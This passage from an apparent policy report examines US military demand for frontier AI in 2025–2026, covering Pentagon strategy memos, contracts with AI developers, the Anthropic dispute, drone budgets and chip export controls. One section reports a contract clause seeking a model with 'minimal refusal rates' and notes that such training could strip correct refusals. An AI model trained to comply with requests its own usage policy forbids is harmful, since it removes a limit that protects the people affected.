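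One of Hegseth's orders directly concerns demand for frontier models. He wrote that the department could not work with models "that are months or years old", and he told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for the latest ones to be in use within 30 days of public release. This was to be a primary criterion in future purchases. In the formula's terms, he set a one-month target for the fielding lag. The target is measured against what the public can use rather than what China has, so the Pentagon would miss it with a six-month-old model even if China had nothing as good. The Biden White House had also set a 30-day limit, but for testing. The Energy Department had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model's nuclear knowledge within 30 days of getting access to it.

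To speed up fielding, Hegseth created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The barriers included security approvals, testing, certification and contracting rules. The Pentagon wrote many of its safeguards itself, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and the memorandum makes no exception for that directive.

Hegseth justified this haste by asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research, it means getting a model to behave as its developers or users intend, but in an administrative document it could also mean agreement between offices. If he meant the AI research sense, he was making the same tradeoff as the teams in the racing model. He estimated neither risk, so a reader can't tell how unreliable a model would have to be before Hegseth would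 prefer to wait.

The contract instruction comes under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth first banned models with ideological "tuning", which he associated with diversity programmes. He then gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, which ran out on 8 July, to add the all-lawful-uses clause, worded as "any lawful use". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* warned contractors that the clause could conflict with their safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies.

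Hegseth listed this change among the approaches he considered essential in the race, so rivalry is part of his justification. But he gave no example of a developer's restriction that had held up an operation, and he did not argue that rival forces gain from having no such restrictions. The clause holds AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force, yet Hegseth did not expressly withdraw the older preference for meaningful human control. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points to the resulting uncertainty, since commanders could disagree about which applies.

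He appealed to the "AI arms race" most explicitly when he told programme managers to insist on open interfaces. These would make it easier for the department to switch suppliers, because they let it replace one company's component with another's without the main contractor's help.

### Trump's directive of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security establishment. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told them to make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff "without delay". He accused unnamed competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. However, he ordered faster purchasing to close the gap between what the public can use and what government staff can use.

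A large part of the directive concerns suppliers. Agencies must make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, explains the directive as a way of managing dependence. He writes that the government is a large customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

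The government has a strong argument that would hold even if China had no AI. If soldiers rely on a model during an operation and its supplier switches it off, they could die because of a decision by company managers, who, unlike commanders, do not answer to elected leaders. This is a good reason to prevent suppliers from interfering during an operation, but a weaker reason to reject limits agreed beforehand, since the Pentagon knows about those when it signs and can plan around them or buy elsewhere.

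Trump also rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which would include Biden's list of prohibited uses. In their place, he barred security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. Biden's list went further in places. For example, it made agencies put a warning on any intelligence report that rested solely on AI output, even if no statute required one. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismissed Trump's references to constitutional rights as "lip service". However, Trump ordered a new governance policy and an update of Directive 3000.09, both within 90 days, and these could restore some of the lost safeguards.

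### What the texts have in common

| Text | Mentions China | On chips and computing | On military adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Yes | Stay two generations ahead | Foundations in place by 2025 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | Yes | Keep advanced chips from China | Not among the stated reasons |
| White House memorandum, October 2024 | No | Develop the best chips at home | Faster, with safeguards |
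| Sullivan, October 2024 | Yes | Limit competitors' access | Faster than rivals |
| Department of War, January 2026 | No | Exploit America's advantage | Newest models within 30 days |
| White House directive, June 2026 | No | More computing for security agencies | Newest models without delay |

Officials named China when they justified export controls or spoke in public, but used vaguer words in orders about adopting AI. The difference in wording means little, because anyone who read "strategic competitors" in 2024 could guess which country Biden meant, and all three memoranda provide for classified annexes, where officials can be more specific.

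Rivalry with China can't by itself explain why the policy on limits reversed, because both Sullivan and Hegseth started from it. Sullivan argued that competition made safeguards more valuable, while Hegseth thought it made delay too dangerous. The change of administration is an obvious alternative explanation. A defender of the 2026 policy could reply that the race had become closer, or that models had become so useful that limiting them now meant giving up more. Either may be true, but neither Hegseth nor Trump gave any measure of China's progress.

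Officials also leave embarrassing reasons out of their justifications. A defence secretary would not write that he wanted a model because its maker had lobbied well or because his staff were tired of old software. The texts are therefore a poor guide to how much each argument influenced the decision.

### Other explanations for the demand

Some of the demand comes from ordinary office work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has complained that the department used too little AI in the past, and he wants it for efficiency as well as for fighting (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). Holland & Knight report that on the day of the AI strategy, the Pentagon also ordered a reorganisation of its main data platform, partly to help it get a clean financial audit for fiscal year 2028. The Pentagon has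 three million staff and would want help with its accounts whatever China did. The White House gave another such motive in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June directive, which it said would speed up adoption "to meet surging demand".

Domestic politics is evident in the 2026 texts. Hegseth attacked diversity programmes, and Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Three days after signing the strategy, Hegseth announced at SpaceX, one of Elon Musk's companies, that Pentagon networks would give staff access to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. But Defense One reports that the strategy is the Pentagon's third in four years for accelerating AI, and that the Biden administration's 2023 version also called for rapid adoption of commercial frontier models. Party politics therefore explains the tone and the missing ethics rules better than it explains the demand for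 frontier AI.

Industrial policy is harder to separate from rivalry. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, see the strategy as deliberately combining defence modernisation, economic competitiveness and geopolitical influence. Officials who regard a strong AI industry as a source of power over China can support American companies for both economic and strategic reasons, and their statements won't show which mattered more.

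Hegseth often spoke of war, but he did not cite the needs of any current war. He asked for a "Wartime" head of the Chief Digital and AI Office and wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", phrases that describe a style of management. The lessons of Ukraine, which Toh and Ayoub count among the pressures for change, may still have influenced him.

Annett and Giordano argue that rivalry puts pressure on American forces to adopt AI sooner, because other states are developing plans for "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used in every kind of military operation. They argue that this pressure can also make an institution less willing to evaluate and debate what it is adopting. Rivalry could plausibly weaken limits on military AI in this way, but they do not identify a test or review that the Pentagon dropped because of it.

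Orders can also fail to change much. Hegseth's demand that every part of the department share its data repeats one from May 2021, so his 30-day deadline for getting new models to users is evidence of how fast he wanted that to happen, not how fast it does.

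## Contracts, budgets and deployments

### The 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, before Hegseth ordered faster adoption in January 2026. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little direction. Doug Matty, who ran the office, said AI helped the department keep its "strategic advantage over our adversaries", but did not name any adversaries. Albon noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) that the Pentagon did not specify the missions either.

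The Pentagon initially committed far less than the contract ceiling, at least to OpenAI. According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, OpenAI's agreement was worth up to $200 million when it was signed in June 2025, but the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 at the time. By the end of March 2026, the recorded total had risen by one dollar and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. If the record is complete, the Pentagon had committed 1 percent of the ceiling after nine months. The record may well be incomplete, because the two sides amended the agreement in February 2026 and the public version does not show everything they added.

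The military had ways to get language models outside the four agreements. CDAO said it was already providing them to senior staff and combatant commands through an Army workspace, and to others through data platforms such as Maven. The agreements are therefore a poor measure of how much the military used these models, and are more useful as evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from the companies that make them.

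### What the Pentagon asked the companies for

The Intercept sued for the contract papers under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements that cover much more than software sales. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and their engineers and policy experts would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises that simulate crises. In return, the department could brief them on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for adopting AI.

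Two of the provisions bear on rivalry. Google was to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", and all four companies were to forecast the risks of forthcoming models so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise". They are better evidence than a speech because the Pentagon wrote them into working documents that it did not expect the public to read. They show what the department wanted to know about rivals, but they don't establish that it would have bought less without the rivalry.

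The same provisions complicate the causal question because they let sellers help describe the threat that justifies the sale. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that developers' risk forecasts had so far offered little evidence and had stressed risks that suit the companies, including "a purported AI arms race". The Brennan Center has a similar worry about industry leaders helping to oversee technologies in which they have a financial stake. Probably few people outside these companies know what the next models will do, which is a reason to consult the companies but also makes their forecasts hard for the Pentagon to check.

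The Pentagon and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 February 2026 to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. Under the amendment, OpenAI's engineers would work inside the military and could go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The government blacked out the entire text of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' equivalent classified-network agreements, which may have one.

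### The dispute over refusals

The most disputed clause in OpenAI's contract documents seeks a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found it in an updated version of the contract labelled P00003. A separate document, signed by both sides, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026.

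OpenAI denies ever accepting the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft by the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the department had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. However, The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

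Asked whether the document was part of the final agreement, the Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had approached OpenAI, the attorney told the journalists to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that there might be "wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract.

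The 6 February signature does not settle who is right, because a draft and a final text can carry the same version number. But by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon proposed the clause, so the department asked a developer for a model that seldom refuses, though it may not have got one.

A military has an innocent reason to ask for fewer refusals. Many refusals are mistakes, like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a military that regularly handles weapons and disease data would encounter more of these than most customers. But a general request for fewer refusals also covers the correct ones. A developer could keep every prohibition in its usage policy and still supply a model trained to comply with requests the policy forbids. On a closed network, such training would remove the only limit that doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation.

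### Budgets for drones and AI

The largest published sums are for something other than frontier AI. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion in fiscal year 2026 for what CDO Magazine (2025) called AI and autonomy. A senior defence official broke the figure down for reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*.

| Part of the fiscal 2026 request | Amount |
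|---|---|
| Aerial drones | $9.4 billion |
| Vessels on the water | $1.7 billion |
| Autonomy software and other shared technology | $1.2 billion |
| Underwater craft | $734 million |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million |

Aerial drones account for about 70 percent of the total. Some of the money is for remotely operated craft, which may use no AI. CDO Magazine lists a further $200 million for "AI and automation technologies", though this need not go to frontier models. Sherman (2025) reports in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* how scattered the money is, which makes it hard for outsiders to work out what any of it buys.

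The Pentagon requested much more for fiscal year 2027. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports a request of $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics", meaning supply under enemy attack. Another $21 billion would go to munitions, defences against drones and advanced systems such as uncrewed combat aircraft. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) combines the two amounts into a total of about $75 billion.

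Nearly all of the first sum would go to one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. That comparison exaggerates the growth because the request includes things that other offices used to pay for. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it brings together "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance. A fairer comparison is $53.6 billion against the previous year's $13.4 billion, a fourfold rise, although the two categories don't match exactly.

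The Pentagon may not get the money. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the group's request is in the base budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. In April, the outlet considered the prospects for future reconciliation bills dim. Jules Hurst, then the department's acting comptroller, said the Pentagon had put fast-changing technology in the reconciliation part of the request because it would have more freedom over when to spend those funds.

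Rivalry with China partly explains the drones. The group took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. But when Lieutenant General Steven Whitney justified the 2027 request, he gave the example of Ukraine, where drones fight other drones and designs change within weeks. An American planner could have drawn the same lesson from that war even if China had no drones.

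The two kinds of demand overlap in some cases. For example, the Pentagon is running a $100 million prize challenge for drone swarms that obey spoken commands. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, one team would use OpenAI's models to translate a commander's words into digital instructions, and xAI is competing separately. OpenAI said the work fits its usage policy. The model would pass on orders rather than choose targets, though a mistranslated order could still send a swarm to the wrong place.

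### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth proposed on 30 September 2026 to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page order of 30 November that sets the schedule. The planning team, Project Agincourt, was to tell the armed services by 4 December how to create careers in robotics, and to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the year. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the headquarters operating by 1 October.

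A new command of this kind requires legislation. The team's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate whatever authority he already has, which suggests they intend to go ahead in some form either way. As of early December 2026, the command is still at the planning stage, with deadlines set.

The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Frontier models are expensive to run and need large computers, so a small autonomous attack drone is more likely to carry a narrow program that recognises vehicles. Better language models could still help staff plan missions or coordinate a swarm. The command is strong evidence that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons, but much weaker evidence that it needs Claude or ChatGPT to make them.

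### GenAI.mil

Most military staff who use a frontier model at work probably do so in an office. The Pentagon launched the GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026. Officials had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute with Anthropic disrupted the plan.

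All three models on the portal are cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. The Pentagon recommends its version of ChatGPT for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms.

A department official nonetheless said the expansion was moving "at wartime speed" to adapt faster than adversaries. The remark is an example of officials using the language of rivalry to describe ordinary office software.

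The dates also show roughly how long the Pentagon takes to field new models. In December 2025 officials said that the other models would follow soon, but the next two, both among the country's best-known chatbots, arrived almost nine months later. This was the first public test of whether Hegseth's 30-day target had sped up deployment. The nine months included approving new suppliers' systems, which the Pentagon has to do only once, so later versions could arrive much faster.

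### Classified networks

Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems when negotiations with Anthropic collapsed. The department quickly turned to Anthropic's competitors and reached an agreement with OpenAI on the day Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says it kept limits on domestic surveillance and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to other developers.

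On 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger group of agreements. *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, lists OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI. Fudan University counts eight companies. The department said the companies had accepted "any lawful use" as the standard, according to the New York Times report *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (Barnes, 2026).

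Not all seven companies on the list are substitutes for Claude. Amazon and Microsoft run data centres that host other companies' models, and Nvidia is best known for chips. But in just over two months the Pentagon went from having one frontier developer on its classified systems to having agreements with several, and each had accepted the standard that Anthropic refused. The agreements only gave permission to begin, and installing the models and connecting them to military data came afterwards.

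### Maven and the war with Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Claude's role in these strikes is much harder to establish.

There is good evidence that the military used Claude in the war. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times article, attributes this to two anonymous people familiar with the technology. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, the military's headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's services in the bombardment for purposes including "target identification".

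Nobody has publicly explained what "target identification" involved. It might mean summarising reports about a site an analyst had already chosen, or proposing new sites from raw intelligence. Maven also has older image-recognition software that finds objects in pictures and video without a language model, so Claude was not necessarily involved in every target that passed through Maven.

Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, and this matters most for a strike on the first day of the war that killed about 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, which is plausible given that limit. Newsweek reports that officials have blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had published no findings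 by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers have written to defence officials with concerns that the department put adoption ahead of governance. These accounts neither show nor rule out that Claude contributed to the deaths.

The war provides some evidence of demand, because the military kept using Claude in combat after Hegseth had declared its maker a security risk. Commanders evidently thought that removing it immediately would do more harm than keeping it.

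### Replacing Claude

By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to others. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters on the 10th that "about 90%" had switched. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier and the rest was on course to follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether the 90% referred to programs, users or something else.

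Michael praised the substitutes, saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". His account deserves some caution, since the department was defending its treatment of Anthropic in court and he had good reason to call the change a success. He was also comparing new releases of ChatGPT with the version of Claude the military had been running, which was probably not Anthropic's latest, and Grok's speed does not show that it was accurate.

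Two officials with access to GenAI.mil gave Vincent more mixed accounts. One uses the portal for everything possible and refuses to see staff whose work has not been through AI at least once. The other pays for Claude at home and claimed to finish work there in 20 minutes that takes four hours on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil cannot work inside an email inbox, build agents or let other software call its models.

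In the second complaint, the official mostly missed the connections between a model and everyday tools. Claude would have lacked those on the same portal, so the complaint does not prove that Claude is twelve times as good as its replacements. Access may also vary, because the Pentagon was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents with GenAI.mil in July. The portal is unclassified and never offered Claude, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the replacements work in Maven.

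A developer's bargaining power depends partly on how hard its model is to replace, and the switch away from Claude is a rare real example of how hard that can be. Replacing Claude seems to have been difficult at first. The military kept using it during the opening of a war and needed more than six months to move most of the work. But the switch proved manageable for the Pentagon, and Maven, which was closest to the fighting, was not the last to move. This may be partly because soldiers already used the model through Palantir's software, which they could keep while the model underneath changed.

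Neither the cost of switching nor its effect on operations is public. If switching caused a mission to fail or be delayed, officials would have little wish to mention it. We can infer that Hegseth preferred the consequences, whatever they were, to the two limits Anthropic wanted. He may have cared less about the uses those limits covered than about showing other developers that a supplier could not dictate terms.

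Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because its developer might fall behind. This is a sensible reason to have several suppliers. Having several suppliers also means that the next developer to insist on a limit will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February.

### Whether projects follow the Pentagon's own guidelines

The Pentagon has its own safeguards, separate from anything developers ask for. It adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and a 2021 memorandum set out six tenets of "responsible AI" on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. In 2022 the department turned these into 64 lines of work. Like Sullivan, it expected trust to speed up adoption.

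The January 2026 strategy broadened "responsible AI", which had referred to the military's own caution, to include removing restrictions set by others. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, Hegseth's memo "clarified" that the term means using models free of such usage-policy constraints.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) study, published on 14 October 2026, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included tools to recognise targets automatically, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the officials had taken at least first steps towards following the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. But four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone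 would monitor the system continuously after it entered use.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, while four teams reported none. Teams that look for risks usually find some, so the four that reported none could be more worrying. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when monitoring plans may not yet exist.

The ten projects are a small part of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, so we can't use the answers to estimate a rate for the whole department. The officials were also describing their own work, and GAO did not set out to compare frontier models with other AI. The survey is still useful because people working on weapons projects told GAO that the guidelines do not shape their requirements, which official strategies would not reveal.

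The staffing figures are firmer. The division that helps projects apply the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing problem and to define who does what in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI. It had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

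The tenets are also not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo rather than a formal instruction. If developers drop their limits because the military has its own, they will be relying partly on voluntary guidelines with three people to promote them. Binding law and Directive 3000.09 would still apply, but they cover less.

### Gaps in the public record

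The government publishes less about these purchases than about most others. The journalist Jack Poulson explains that "other transaction" agreements do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending. His article *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that the Pentagon also deleted once-public entries for roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts. An official defended the deletion on national security grounds.

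Redactions make it unclear whether OpenAI can stop a forbidden use of its model, which is the most important question about its agreement. The hidden "System Oversight" section might give the company that power, or it might only require the two sides to hold meetings. A former Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept (2026) in March that OpenAI could clear up doubts about its limits only by releasing the contract. Even the full contract would not show what soldiers typed into the model. That information would be in the usage logs, which the military keeps when the model runs on a closed network.

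Contracts also seldom record why a buyer wanted something. The released papers and officials' remarks mention "adversaries", but that term could justify buying AI for either target lists or travel forms, so it cannot show how much a rival's progress affected a purchase. Internal comparisons of American and Chinese systems might show this, but if any exist, they are not among the released papers. The papers also don't show whether chip controls affected the department's requests.

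Some of this information may not exist. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that federal agencies start collecting and applying lessons from their AI purchases. Without such records, even the Pentagon may not know which of a developer's restrictions, if any, delayed an operation, or what it cost to replace Claude.

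## The record of chip export controls since 2022

At first, Washington only tightened its chip controls, but in 2025 it began to loosen some of them. The Pentagon signed its first agreements with frontier developers the same year, so comparing the dates is a rough test of whether tighter controls coincide with greater military demand.

### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could both exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips, so that China could not easily replace American chips with its own.

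Nvidia's H800 had plenty of computing power, but its slower link kept it outside the rule. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and relied on two other measures. The first, total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, which puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, the same as one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second, performance density, divides this score by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the limit.

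| Total processing performance | Performance density | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Strict |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Strict |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lighter |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lighter |

The H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. That is more than three times the strict limit, so its density doesn't matter. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the bureau ignores that figure.

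Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit under the same thresholds. It does 148 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without a licence until April 2025.

But the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's. When answering a request, a language model spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so the H20 was much better at running models than its score suggests. The thresholds were based on what matters most for training, while running models was becoming a larger part of the computing work.

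The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated.

### The diffusion rule and the reversals of 2025

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that the rule also covered the parameters of closed AI models, which developers do not publish. The rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

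Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the diffusion rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security also stopped enforcing some older licence requirements for particular countries, which the diffusion rule had rewritten. In May 2026 the bureau had to remind exporters that they still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' operations abroad (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

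The policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration required licences for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's similar MI308, and evidently did not intend to grant them. According to *Market Opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*, China had provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and 24 percent of AMD's. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration promised the licences in July. In August Trump confirmed that, in return for the licences, the two companies would give the government 15 percent of their Chinese sales.

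Beijing then reportedly barred Chinese companies from buying the H20 (Malay Mail, 2025). At the end of September, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklists to companies owned by listed firms. It suspended that extension for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). In December, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) describes as at least a generation ahead of China's best chip.

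The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made that promise a rule on 15 January. The H200 scores 15,800 against the rule's limit of 21,000, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second against a limit of 6,500. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so it stayed under the presumption of denial.

The rule has conditions that protect American buyers as well as American security. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States. It may send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who rents the chips remotely, and the sale must not break the existing bans on sales to military customers.

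The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through there for testing, and the US government collects a 25 percent tariff on them.

### The rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing to Chinese technology companies. Chips used this way never enter China, so a rule about where chips can be shipped does little to stop the practice.

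Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule about who uses exported chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security filed on 16 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence for any shipment, anywhere in the world, if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading its Chinese customers across them.

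The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because the bureau thinks chips sent to these countries are at high risk of being diverted to China. American companies with data centres there are exempt. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts do not need one. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule.

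The Commerce Department seems to have published the rule reluctantly. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed the White House had forced Commerce to act. The rule came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia, following reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including export controls.

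The day after the filing, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Effects on China's supply of computing

Smugglers leave few records, so estimates of how many chips they carry vary widely. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. The high figure would be enough to supply several very large data centres, but at the low figure smuggling would be a minor problem. Chip rental through companies such as Megaspeed may have mattered more, because much of it was legal until November 2026.

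China's own output is growing from a low base. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose 4,348 percent in the first half of 2025, from about 65 million yuan a year earlier to 2.88 billion yuan ($407 million), according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes U.S. Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in a single quarter of 2026, about six times Cambricon's revenue for that half-year. Huawei is a larger Chinese producer, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that it could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

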